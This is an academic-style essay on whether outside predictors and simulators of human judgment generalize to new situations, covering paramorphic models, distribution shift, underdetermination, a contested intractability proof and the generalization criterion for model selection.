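# Whether Outside Predictors of Human Judgment Generalize to New and Counterfactual Situations

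## Outside predictors, simulators and the argument between them

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists build systems that predict what people will choose or how they will judge a case. Many of these systems are outside predictors, which use data about a person's past judgments to predict new ones without claiming to reproduce how the person arrives at them. Others are simulators, which make predictions by running a process meant to match the one in the person. An old argument holds that outside predictors work on familiar cases but fail on new ones, while simulators work on both. This argument bears on how far an economist can trust a forecast about an untried policy, and on whether a machine that learned people's values from their past answers would still serve those values in a situation the answers never covered.

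### One party, three predictions

A town forbids loud noise after 10 PM. On New Year's Eve a household plans a party that will run past midnight. The hosts have invited every neighbour within earshot, and all of them have agreed to the noise. The case comes from *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI systems should treat rules as low-effort stand-ins for agreements. Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether most people would say that the hosts act wrongly, and has several hundred earlier verdicts on noise. People condemned nearly all the loud noise after 10 PM, but in none of those earlier cases had everyone affected agreed to it.

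A theory-free predictor, which economists call a black box, is an outside predictor built from a general-purpose learning method with no assumptions specific to human psychology. As Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, the analyst fixes a set of candidate rules that each turn a case's description into a predicted answer, and the computer searches the set for the rule with the smallest average error on the data. In machine learning the set is very large. A random forest, for instance, consists of many decision trees. Each tree divides the cases by simple questions (after ten? louder than talk?) and predicts the most common past answer in each resulting group. The forest then combines their predictions. No tree can divide the cases by unanimous consent, because that feature has the same value in every past case. The trees therefore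 group the party with the loud noises after ten, and the forest predicts that people will condemn it.

A theory-based model is a formula or procedure, with few adjustable numbers, that encodes a claim about how people choose or judge. Liang's example is a formula for the sure payment that a person would find as good as a lottery paying zᵢ with probability pᵢ:

(Σ pᵢ zᵢ^α)^(1/α)

The analyst fits only α. At α = 1 a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth $50, and at α = 0.5, which describes someone who dislikes risk, it is worth $25. Fitting α can produce only a member of this family, whatever the data look like.

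For the party, a suitable formula is the one that Levine and colleagues use to measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement x, the Nash product:

∏ Δuᵢ(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is what person i gains from the arrangement compared with no agreement. If the host gains 5 units from a late party and two neighbours gain 2 and 1, the product is 10, compared with 0 if the party stops at ten o'clock. If the second neighbour would instead lose 2, the product is −20. Two losses would multiply to a positive number, so the formula also needs the condition that nobody loses. Levine and colleagues propose the product as a standard for machines to aim at. A researcher could use it to predict people's verdicts by assuming that they accept any arrangement that scores above zero, which would mean they accept the party in the first example.

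A simulator for the same case might use what Levine and colleagues call virtual bargaining. It models each neighbour's wishes and worries, simulates a negotiation between them, and predicts the verdict from the deal they reach. It also predicts acceptance. If one neighbour falls ill at eleven and wants to sleep, the simulator reruns the negotiation with that change and reverses its prediction. The random forest has no column for illness, so its prediction stays the same. Virtual bargaining counts as a simulator only if people also judge such cases by working out what the parties would agree to. A person who imagines herself in the neighbours' position and asks whether she would mind the noise is also a simulator, using her own mind as the model.

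These kinds overlap. A researcher who holds that people really do multiply gains in their heads is treating the formula as a simulator. A formula can also be so flexible that it hardly differs from a black box. Liang reports a measure of this, restrictiveness, on which a model scores 0 if it can fit any pattern of answers and 1 if it fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline. A popular version of prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, scores 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes, which means it would also have fitted many patterns of choices that people might have made but did not. Hybrid models are learning methods that take the output or the ingredients of a theory-based model as inputs. The forest would become one if the researcher added each case's Nash product to the file.

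### Why a good fit does not reveal the process

Accuracy alone cannot settle which kind of system one has. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, the psychologist Paul Hoffman (1960) studied how judges combine test scores and similar facts into a rating, and predicted the ratings with a weighted sum of the facts. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The best weighted sum correlated 0.948 with his ratings, and once Hoffman allowed for the judge's inconsistency between two sittings, nothing was left to explain. Hoffman also asked the judge to divide 100 points among the nine items by their importance to him. His points differed from the fitted weights, especially on three items. The formula fitted a second judge's ratings less well (0.829), but that judge's points agreed closely with the weights. Two judges are a small sample, and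 the first may have had poor insight into his own judgment, but a near-perfect formula did not guarantee a match with the judge's own account.

In another of Hoffman's cases, a counselling psychologist rated people's sociability. He described an elaborate method in which some scales counted only in pairs and only at the extremes. A formula based on that description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91.

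Hoffman's general point is that different mathematical formulas can predict a judge's ratings equally well. Suppose that X + Y predicts the ratings with 95% accuracy. Then the positive square root of X² + Y² + 2XY does too, since the expression under the root is (X + Y)². Even if the prediction were perfect, nobody could tell from the ratings which formula the judge was "using". Hoffman borrowed a term for this from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. He called a formula for a judge *paramorphic* because it may likewise be right at one level of description and wrong about the underlying structure.

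This did not trouble Hoffman, who thought that a model need not resemble anything inside the judge. But the two formulas in his example disagree when X + Y is negative. If X = −2 and Y = −1, the sum is −3 and the positive root is +3. A researcher who had watched the judge only on positive scores would have found that both formulas fit equally well, even though they give opposite predictions for this case.

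Language models trained on human answers raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, and they are the hardest systems to classify. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen of them on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. They write that such models "posit no architecture, commit to no mechanism", which makes the models outside predictors. Levine and colleagues similarly describe training on judged cases as a search for the closest precedent. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the same argument against Centaur, the best-known model of this type. It calls Centaur's generality across 160 tasks "in a sense" an illusion, because a statistical fit to many experiments supplies no cognitive mechanism. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) does call Centaur a simulator, but in the looser sense of a source of artificial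 data for trying out theories. Liang allows that a language model may have learned from its training some representation of what it is to be human, which would keep its answers human-like in new settings, but she sees no guarantee of this.

A prompt can also switch the same language model from one kind of procedure to another. Levine and colleagues told models either to find the rule that governs a case and apply it, or to simulate a negotiation among the people affected. In cases where everyone gains if someone breaks a rule, models had low accuracy when told to follow rules and were nearly perfect when told to simulate bargaining. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on the contractualist ideal, so the result shows how well the models carried out the procedure but not whether people use it.

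Evidence about process has to come from something other than final answers. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that features of how a task unfolds reliably separate people from current AI agents even when both perform equally well. Some researchers build the process into the model. The CORE model of *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) combines components with a long history in cognitive science and fits them to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. It is as broad as a black-box model but is built from the parts of a psychological theory. Whether it is a simulator depends on whether those parts correspond to anything in people.

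### Theory-theory and simulation theory

Philosophers of mind have a related dispute about how ordinary people predict one another. According to theory-theory, people rely on a largely unconscious theory of the mind, made up of everyday laws. One such law is that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide on that action. According to simulation theory, people instead use their own mind as a model of the other person's (*Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). Robert Gordon and Jane Heal launched the modern version of simulation theory in separate papers in 1986. Heal's paper, *Replication and Functionalism* (Heal 2009), contrasts a "functional" strategy with a "replicative" one. *Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols 1992), which rejects simulation theory, explains the difference by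 comparing two ways to predict how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can calculate the behaviour from a textbook on aerodynamics, or she can test a model in a wind tunnel. Simulation is like the wind tunnel test, in that a person disconnects her decision-making from action, feeds it pretend beliefs and desires, and waits for the decision. She can also predict her own decisions this way in situations that have not occurred, for instance by imagining footsteps in the basement and noticing what she decides to do.

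Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that pretending to have another person's beliefs requires a theory of minds, just as pretending to be a suspension bridge in the wind requires knowledge of physics. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that a theory is unnecessary when the simulator and its target are relevantly alike. Goldman, quoted in Davies (1994), *The Mental Simulation Debate*, set two conditions: the same or a relevantly similar process must drive both, and both must start from the same or relevantly similar states. Heal also limited what simulation can predict. Predicting what a drug will do to someone's state of mind requires facts about the drug, since no chain of reasons leads from the pill to the mood. Many philosophers now hold that people both theorize and simulate. The dispute supplies Goldman's two conditions, but it cannot decide the case against black boxes, because the theory-theorist's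 mind-reader resembles a theory-based model and neither camp defends a theory-free one.

### The argument in four premises

1. Many different rules fit people's past judgments, and these rules disagree about new cases.
2. A theory-free predictor has only its data and a general preference for simple rules to choose among them.
3. A simulator runs the same process as the person, so its answers change as the person's do.
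4. The judgments that matter most concern new cases or follow reflection, meaning more information, time or argument.

If all four hold, a simulator is the better guide in the cases where guidance matters most. The argument as it stands does not cover theory-based models, because they rely on a formula as well as data. How much the formula helps depends on whether it is still true of the new case.

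The noise file illustrates premise 1. "People condemn loud noise after ten" and "people condemn loud noise after ten if anyone affected objects" fit it equally well, but they predict different judgments about the party. Oh and Gobet found a similar pattern among eight of their models. On new participants in familiar experiments, the models' prediction errors ranged from 0.509 to 0.537 nats (a unit of error; lower is better). On eighteen experiments outside the training data, they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, so models that had been about equally accurate must have made different predictions there. The premise would fail if a researcher trained many unlike models to equal accuracy on one body of judgments and found that they also agreed on new cases. The models might all still be wrong about those cases, but not because the researcher had chosen the wrong one.

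Premise 2 rests on the flexibility of the learning methods. As Liang notes, a neural network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. The data therefore determine its answers where there are data and constrain them much less elsewhere. There, a preference for simplicity determines the answers, and in the noise file it favours the shorter rule, which ignores consent. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes the same problem with written instructions that make a language model behave like a human subject. A search through a large pool of instructions can keep finding ones that fit the first data set and fail on the next, while an instruction grounded in theory, such as "You are self-interested but fair", is likely to carry over to a new game. The paper proposes selecting instructions on one source of data and checking them on a related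 but distinct source, which suggests that varied data can partly substitute for theory.

A theory-free predictor that matched the best theory-based models and simulators on new kinds of problem would count against premise 2. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) defends roughly this prospect, arguing that a model trained on enough behaviour can absorb regularities that hold beyond its training tasks. If a language model does succeed on new problems, a defender of the premise can reply that it must have become a simulator. That reply is fair only if something besides the success supports it, such as evidence about the model's process, because otherwise no success could count against the premise.

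Premise 3 is close to a truism when "same" is strict, since an identical process with identical inputs gives identical answers (chance aside). No actual simulator is that close to its target, so the premise depends on small differences in process or starting point producing only small errors. It would fail if simulators that did well on familiar cases diverged from people's answers as the cases changed. The mistakes people make when they imagine themselves in another's place are relevant here. The performance of predictors with no matching process also matters, because if they followed the changes in people's answers equally well, premise 3 could be true and still give no reason to prefer a simulator.

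The case for premise 4 starts from what people want predictions for. Liang points out that artificial subjects are useful to behavioural science only where researchers do not already have the data. Levine and colleagues expect AI agents to meet situations in which they cannot know whether others would endorse an action. In one of their test cases, an agent needs a research collaborator's protected file and cannot reach the collaborator to ask. Judgments after reflection are also missing from the record, because the person has not yet reflected. Two findings would count against the premise. One is that most of the decisions such systems face, weighted by what is at stake, are much like recorded cases. The other is that people who get more time and information seldom change their verdicts. Neither finding could refute the premise alone, because "matter most" is partly a judgment of value, and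 someone may care more about one unprecedented decision than about a million routine ones.

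## What counts as a new situation, and why past data do not settle it

Premises 1 and 4 both concern new cases, but a case can be new in several ways, some of which do little harm to a predictor's accuracy. To separate them, let x be the description of a case and y a person's judgment of it. P(x) is how often case x comes up, as a share of all cases, and P(y|x) is the probability that a person facing case x gives judgment y. In the noise file, x lists the hour, the loudness and whether everyone affected agreed, and y is "wrong" or "acceptable". If 95 of 100 residents judge that loud music at 11 PM is wrong when the neighbours did not agree to it, then P(wrong|x) = 0.95 for that case.

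### Changes in the cases and changes in the answers

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose that 90% of the town's past noise cases fell on weekdays, and that a predictor is wrong on 5% of weekday cases and 30% of weekend cases. On a held-out test, which uses data kept back from fitting but drawn from the same source, the predictor's error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If half of next year's cases fall on weekends, the error rises to 17.5%, even though people would judge any given case as they did before.

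A researcher who expects this shift can use the old data to estimate the loss of accuracy in advance, by weighting each old case by P_new(x)/P_old(x). Weekend cases then count five times as much as before (0.5/0.1) and weekday cases a little over half as much (0.5/0.9). The method fails where P_old(x) is zero, as it is for the New Year's party with everyone's consent, because there are no old answers to reweight.

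Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). If the residents come to tolerate noise until midnight, they judge the same 11 PM case differently. Past data on that case would not show the change unless it had begun before the data ended.

| Kind of novelty | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New people from the same population | Neither P(x) nor P(y\|x) | Another hundred residents judge the old cases |
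| New case inside the familiar range | Only the particular x | Noise at 10:40, when the file has 10:30 and 10:50 |
| Covariate shift among familiar cases | P(x) | More of the cases fall at weekends |
| Case outside the familiar range | P(x), which was zero there | A party that everyone affected agreed to |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x) | Residents come to tolerate noise until midnight |
| Wholly new task | The possible values of x or y | Residents set a fine instead of giving a verdict |

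Whether a change counts as a concept shift or a covariate shift depends on what x includes. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) studies predictions that cross from one domain to another, where a domain is a single source of data, such as one group of people or one set of problems. In one example, the first domain is students at Caltech, a science university, and the second is a representative group of online participants. If x describes only the lottery on offer, any difference between the groups' answers is a concept shift. If x also includes age and education, the same difference may be a covariate shift, because people of the same age and education may answer alike in both groups, with only the mix of backgrounds differing.

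Another of their examples compares simple lotteries with compound ones, in which the prize may be a ticket to another lottery. The two can have exactly the same final odds. If an analyst records only those odds, people will appear to give two different answers to the same x. Recording how the lottery was presented as well makes them two different cases.

More generally, a concept shift becomes a covariate shift once x includes whatever made people answer differently. If the noise file had omitted consent, the verdict on the party would have looked like a change in how people judge loud noise after ten. The distinction is still useful because Andrews and colleagues found that black-box methods seem to transfer worse when the lotteries change than when people's answers to the same lotteries change. But researchers cannot draw this distinction from past judgments alone, because they must first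 know which facts people respond to. The same problem arises when policy or the judge's own circumstances change.

### Cases near in wording and far in meaning

Whether a situation counts as new also depends on how one measures its distance from familiar ones. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded thirty moral scenarios from earlier studies so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. In one original, a person "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". The new version replaced "shame" with "shave". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, where negative numbers mean morally bad. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model released in 2024, barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. In another scenario, someone closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in. When the neighbour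 became an elderly mosquito, people's average rating rose from −2.36 to 1.22, while the model's went from −3.47 to −3.28.

The shaving case is well within the familiar range when measured by letters, but what the person did and why make it a different act. People responded to the act, so that is the relevant basis for comparing cases when predicting their judgments. A case can also differ greatly in wording but little in meaning, as when someone translates the party story into Portuguese.

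These items are weak evidence about what language models can do in general. GPT-4o-mini is small and old by current standards, and it may have read "shave" as a slip for "shame", as a human reader could. But the items show that a test case can be familiar by one measure and new by another, and that a predictor fitted with the wrong measure will treat different cases as alike.

The line between a case outside the familiar range and a new task is also unclear. Andrews and colleagues cite Külpmann and Kuzmics (2022), who fitted models to games in which each player has two moves and tested them on games with three. The larger game could count as either. A formula that takes any payoff table as input applies to both sizes unchanged, but a black box with one input for each cell of the smaller table cannot accept the larger one.

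### Ten fines and three predictions

An invented example shows that many rules can fit the same judgments (premise 1) and that a theory-free predictor has little basis for choosing among them (premise 2). A judge sets fines for careless acts that injure people. A researcher has ten of her decisions, two for each number of victims from one to five. The judge sets fines in multiples of $10,000, and she fined both offenders in each pair the same amount.

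| Victims | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine ($1,000s) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

With n for the number of victims, two rules reproduce all ten fines:

- 10 + 10n
- 20n^0.7, rounded to the nearest ten

Before rounding, the second rule, the curve, gives 20, 32.5, 43.2, 52.8 and 61.7. After rounding, the two rules agree on every observed case, so no test on these data can separate them. For an accident with fifty victims, however, the straight line gives $510,000 and the curve about $310,000. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is compatible with more than one rule.

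A decision tree trained on the ten fines sorts the accidents into groups by number of victims and predicts the average past fine in each group. The last group covers accidents with more than 4.5 victims. Both past fines in that group were $60,000, so the tree predicts $60,000 for the accident with fifty victims and would predict the same for five thousand. Since its predictions are averages of past fines, none can exceed the largest of the ten.

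A straight-line fit to the data rises by $10,000 for each additional victim and extends that rate without limit, so it predicts $510,000. The extension follows from the form of the equation, and nothing about the judge supports it.

The researcher could add a claim about human psychology, that each further victim raises the fine, but by less than the one before. Some rules with this property set the fine for n victims at 20n^b thousand dollars, with b between 0 and 1. Any exponent from 0.63 to 0.72 reproduces all ten fines after rounding, and the predictions for fifty victims then run from about $235,000 to $334,000. The added claim rules out the answers from both the tree and the line, but the remaining predictions still differ by up to almost $100,000.

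The constraint may also be false. The recorded fines rise by equal steps, so a general preference for simplicity would favour the straight line. To keep the constraint, the researcher has to attribute the equal steps to rounding. The judge might regard fifty injuries as a disaster of a different kind, or the law might cap fines at $200,000.

More data of the same kind would not help. A thousand further fines for one to five victims could follow the same pattern and leave the disagreement where it was. A single accident with ten victims would be more useful, because the tree predicts $60,000, the curve about $100,000 and the line $110,000. Even so, no finite file removes underdetermination altogether. Take any rule that fits and add

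c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5).

The predictions for one to five victims do not change, because in each case one of the brackets is zero, but a suitable c can produce any fine for fifty victims. Busemeyer and Wang use polynomials similarly in their work on choosing among models.

The three predictions differed because each method has its own inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data. Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that theory-free methods all share the same preference for simple rules. The tree and the line are both simple, but their predictions differ by $450,000. The premise is sound if it means only that a method's inductive bias determines its predictions where there are no data, and that nobody chose a general-purpose method's bias for its fit to human judgment.

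### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no practical method can pick the right rule for human behaviour as a whole, which underdetermination alone does not establish. The paper offers a proof that the task is computationally intractable, meaning the time and data required grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

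The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things that people might do in them. The examples are free of noise and bias. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and a program that does the job is guaranteed to exist. Her program A may be at most K symbols long. In a situation s, people might show any of the behaviours in a set B_s, which is part of the set B of all possible behaviours. She succeeds if, with some non-negligible probability, she finds a program for which

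Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the length of the situation's description, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, though not too fast. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than that.

The proof shows by reduction that a fast solution to this problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of samples, each pairing a string of bits with a single bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to find out which.

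Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem as though they were human behaviour, test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat this many times and keep the best program. If the best program clearly beat chance, she would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". She would be right with high probability, so she would have a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. Schröder and colleagues apply the result to language models. They argue that because companies trained these models in a feasible time, there must be inputs on which the models do not respond as people do.

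The main published objection is that the meaning of D changes partway through the argument. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D is introduced as the distribution of human behaviour, but the reduction requires a method that works for every distribution a computer can sample efficiently. The proof shows that each learning method fails on some such distribution, but not that human behaviour is one of the distributions on which all of them fail. Similarly, elsewhere in computer science, a general class of problems can be intractable in the worst case although many of its members are easy.

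Guerzhoy supports the objection by applying the proof to cases where its conclusion is false. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The proof would then imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it years ago. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

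Human behaviour also has much structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks, such as chess moves that obey the rules of chess. A method whose inductive bias suits that structure might succeed where a blind search would not, as networks designed for images did with photographs. A defender of the proof could answer that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so their behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can execute arbitrary algorithms. If the data include the intermediate steps on paper, he adds, learning may become easier, and if the data omit them, the problem may no longer be a natural one. He also says that a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like". He claims only that it is an open question whether human behaviour is learnable.

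In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds that arguments of this type depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. He also argues from evolution that if no feasible physical process could produce organisms with human-level language, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. This argument has some force against the view that human-like systems are intractable to build by any route, but less against the claim about learning, because evolution did not work by imitating a record of human behaviour.

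The objection about D succeeds, so the theorem has little bearing on whether a predictor can learn people's judgments of noise, gambles or promises. Even a repaired theorem would not favour simulators, because Dr. Ingenia may use any method, and the result would therefore also apply to a researcher who tries to build a simulator from observed behaviour. Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?*, formalized that researcher's task, which is to infer from a system's behaviour the processes that could have produced it. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, describe generating theories of such processes as provably intractable too. A simulator avoids this difficulty only if its process comes from a source other than the behavioural record, as when a person uses her own mind.

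### Whether broad training data make new cases familiar

The noise file and the ten fines are tiny datasets. A language model learns from a large share of everything people have published, which surely includes many stories in which neighbours agree to waive a rule, and court reports of accidents with fifty victims. For such a model, the party and the large accident may lie inside the familiar range. In that case, the data can settle what premise 2 leaves to a preference for simple rules.

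Breadth may also change how a model generalizes. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that the scale and richness of experience can fundamentally alter learning, so the best solution to a toy problem may not be the best one at scale, and a solution that handles many tasks reasonably well may differ from the solutions to each task alone. In the example of the fines, far fewer rules would fit the ten decisions together with insurance payments, newspaper outrage and charitable gifts than would fit the ten decisions alone. This is a reason not to draw conclusions about large models from small examples, but it rests on general experience with AI, not on measurements of how models predict moral judgments.

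Schröder and colleagues doubt that breadth is enough. They expect language models, which learn from sequences of words, to generalize to similar sequences and not to similar meanings. They point to stories that test whether a reader can track what a character knows. In one, a character sees a container with a misleading label, and the reader must say what she believes is inside. If the container is transparent, she can see the contents, but models overlooked that detail. The paper's theoretical point is only that nothing guarantees generalization by meaning. To predict failure, one would also have to show that the models' inductive bias follows surface wording, and Schröder and colleagues themselves report that larger models make fewer errors with negations and opposites.

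Even a broad dataset can cover only a small fraction of possible cases. Forty yes-or-no features define about 1.1 trillion cases. The 10.7 million choices on which Oh and Gobet trained their models would cover only about one in 100,000 of them, even if each choice concerned a different case. A predictor can still do well if most features matter separately, because it can learn each one's effect from cases that differ in other respects. It does badly when an unusual combination reverses the verdict, as when consent changes the verdict on noise after ten.

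Broad training data also do not protect against concept shift, because a record of what people have said so far does not include what they will say after they change their minds. Premise 2 therefore applies to broadly trained models more strongly in some cases than in others, and most strongly to rare combinations and changed attitudes. To test it, a researcher has to know whether a case was new to the model. The model may answer correctly because it learned a rule that carries over to new cases or because its training text contained a near-copy of this one, and people outside the company that built the model often cannot inspect that text.

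## The generalization criterion for choosing among models

A researcher who fits a model herself knows which cases were used to fit it, so she can test it on cases that are certainly new. *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2000) turned this into a formal rule, the generalization criterion. The researcher fits each competing model to the results of one experimental design, fixes its parameters, and selects the model that best predicts the results of a different design. Mosier had proposed the idea in 1951, but it received much less attention than cross-validation, in which the test data come from the same design as the fitting data.

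Busemeyer and Wang wanted a rule for picking a model with sound principles from a set that also included overly simple and overly flexible models. They assumed that even the sound model would be wrong in some details.

### The procedure

A design X is the list of conditions in an experiment, such as the pairs of gambles that people choose between. The researcher splits it into a calibration design X₁ and a generalization design X₂, with results S₁ and S₂. For two models, a and b, she finds the numbers θₐ and θ_b that bring each model's predictions closest to S₁. Her measure of closeness is a discrepancy D. It can be the sum of squared errors or the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to what people did. She then keeps θₐ and θ_b as they are, computes each model's predictions Q for X₂, and takes the difference

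g = D[Qₐ(X₂, θₐ), S₂] − D[Q_b(X₂, θ_b), S₂].

If g is positive, model a had the larger error and she chooses b. If g is negative, she chooses a.

In the example of the judge's fines, X₁ is the set of accidents with one to five victims, and X₂ could be a single accident with ten. Let a be the straight line and b the curve 20n^0.7, both in thousands of dollars. For ten victims, the line predicts 110 and the curve predicts 100. If the judge sets the fine at 100, then with squared errors g = 10² − 0² = 100, so the researcher chooses the curve.

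Busemeyer and Wang divide the procedure into six steps:

1. Split the conditions into X₁ and X₂. X₁ must allow precise estimates of each model's numbers, and X₂ must include conditions on which the models disagree.
2. Fit each model to the results from X₁ by minimizing D.
3. Check the standard errors of the fitted numbers. If they are too large, return to step 1.
4. With the numbers fixed, compute each model's predictions for X₂. If the models' predictions are too similar, return to step 1.
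5. Compute D between each model's predictions and the results from X₂.
6. Choose the model with the smallest D.

The fines example fails step 3 because the ten decisions do not determine the curve's exponent precisely. An exponent of 0.65 fits them equally well, but the curve then predicts $90,000 for ten victims, so g is zero and the test cannot distinguish between the models. The researcher would have to add some larger accidents to the calibration design.

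*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) presents a tool that helps with this planning. CogFormerV2, a network trained on 192 million simulated datasets from three families of decision model, can estimate before data collection which design would reveal most about a model's parameters. But the best calibration design may depend on whether the model is right. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) compares ways of choosing which sets of products to offer shoppers. Carefully structured sets gave the best estimates when the fitted model had the same form as the process that generated the choices, but randomly chosen sets may have helped when the forms differed. A researcher choosing X₁ usually does not know whether her model has the right form.

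### Why a larger sample is no substitute for a new design

Most model comparisons use a single design. A likelihood-ratio test compares a model a with a more flexible model b that contains it as a special case, using

G² = 2N(δₐ − δ_b),

where N is the number of observations and δ is a model's average error per observation. The researcher rejects a if G² exceeds a cutoff. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) also works for models that do not contain one another. In place of the cutoff it has a penalty of two points for each additional adjustable number.

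Suppose b has four more adjustable numbers than a, and its average error is lower by 0.001. With 1,000 observations, G² is 2, which is below both the usual cutoff (about 9.5) and the AIC penalty (8), so both methods favour a. With 10,000 observations, G² is 20 and both favour b, because G² grows with the sample size while the cutoff and the penalty stay the same. If every model is wrong in detail, a flexible one can usually get at least slightly closer to the data, and both methods will then favour it once the sample is large enough.

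Cross-validation has the same tendency. The researcher randomly divides the answers into two halves, fits the models on one half and tests them on the other. Suppose that 62% of all shoppers would buy a product. With twenty shoppers in each half, the observed rates might be 55% and 70%, and a model flexible enough to match the first will miss the second. With a million shoppers in each half, both rates will be very close to 62%, so the model that fits the first half best will also predict the second half best.

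A new design avoids this problem. As the sample grows, S₂ approaches the true rates for conditions not used in the fitting, so more data make the test more precise without turning it into a second fit.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the two kinds of test on artificial data in which the true pattern was a sine wave. The candidates were a model built from sine and cosine, two polynomials and a straight line. Cross-validation selected the correct form in 244 of 300 runs and a polynomial in the other 56. The other test, which used points just outside the region where the candidates agreed, selected the correct form in all 300. This is encouraging because the new cases did not have to be far away, but one of the candidates was exactly right, which is unlikely for models of human judgment.

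Busemeyer and Wang regard cross-validation and the generalization criterion as complementary. They recommend cross-validation for smaller samples, when the aim is to predict another sample from the same design, and suggest that researchers could also use it to screen models before a generalization test. Psychologists still disagree about how much weight to give extrapolation. *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood* (2019) supports Navarro's call for more tests on changed conditions and on people unlike the usual young, educated participants. It also cites replies by Evans and by Gronau and Wagenmakers that argue against her.

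### A cubic that fits better and extrapolates worse

Busemeyer and Wang's first example is an imaginary study of shoppers. A product's utility x has 500 levels, from 0.01 to 5.00, and the true share of shoppers who buy rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%. The models are fitted to the true shares at the 350 levels up to 3.50 (the calibration design), so there is no sampling error. They are then tested on the 150 levels from 3.51 to 5.00 (the generalization design).

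The three competing models are a straight line, a cubic polynomial and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0% and 100%. The logistic curve is the principled model, although it is not the formula that generated the rates. Each model's score is its error minus the true formula's error, so zero is perfect. On the calibration levels, the cubic scored 0.21, the logistic curve 1.61 and the line 15.85. On the new levels, the logistic curve did better than the cubic, scoring 3.64 against 9.56. The line had no score there because it predicted that more than 100% of shoppers would buy.

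The fitted cubic explains the reversal. With z = x − 1.755, which measures utility from the middle of the calibration range, it is

0.6425 + 0.3356z − 0.0567z² − 0.0219z³.

The last term lets the cubic flatten at both ends, as the true curve does. At the top of the calibration range it subtracts only 12 percentage points, but it grows with the cube of z, and at x = 5 it subtracts 75. The cubic peaks at a utility of about 3.3 and then falls. These are the purchase rates that the published coefficients imply:

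| Utility | True rate | Logistic curve | Cubic | Line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 96% | 97% | 94% | 104% |
| 4.0 | 98% | 99% | 86% | 118% |
| 4.5 | 99% | 99% | 68% | 131% |
| 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 39% | 145% |

The two extrapolation scores probably contain a printing error, because Busemeyer and Wang report the same values, 3.64 and 9.56, for a second way of splitting the levels. The coefficients imply an even wider gap between the scores in the same direction, so the conclusion still holds.

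In the second split, they calibrated on the 100 levels from 1.51 to 2.50 and replaced the cubic with a fifth-degree polynomial. Again the polynomial fitted best and the logistic curve extrapolated best. When they fitted the models to all 500 levels at once, the polynomial's error was 0.006, compared with 1.75 for the logistic curve. A shop that could collect data over the whole range and expected no products outside it would therefore do better with the polynomial.

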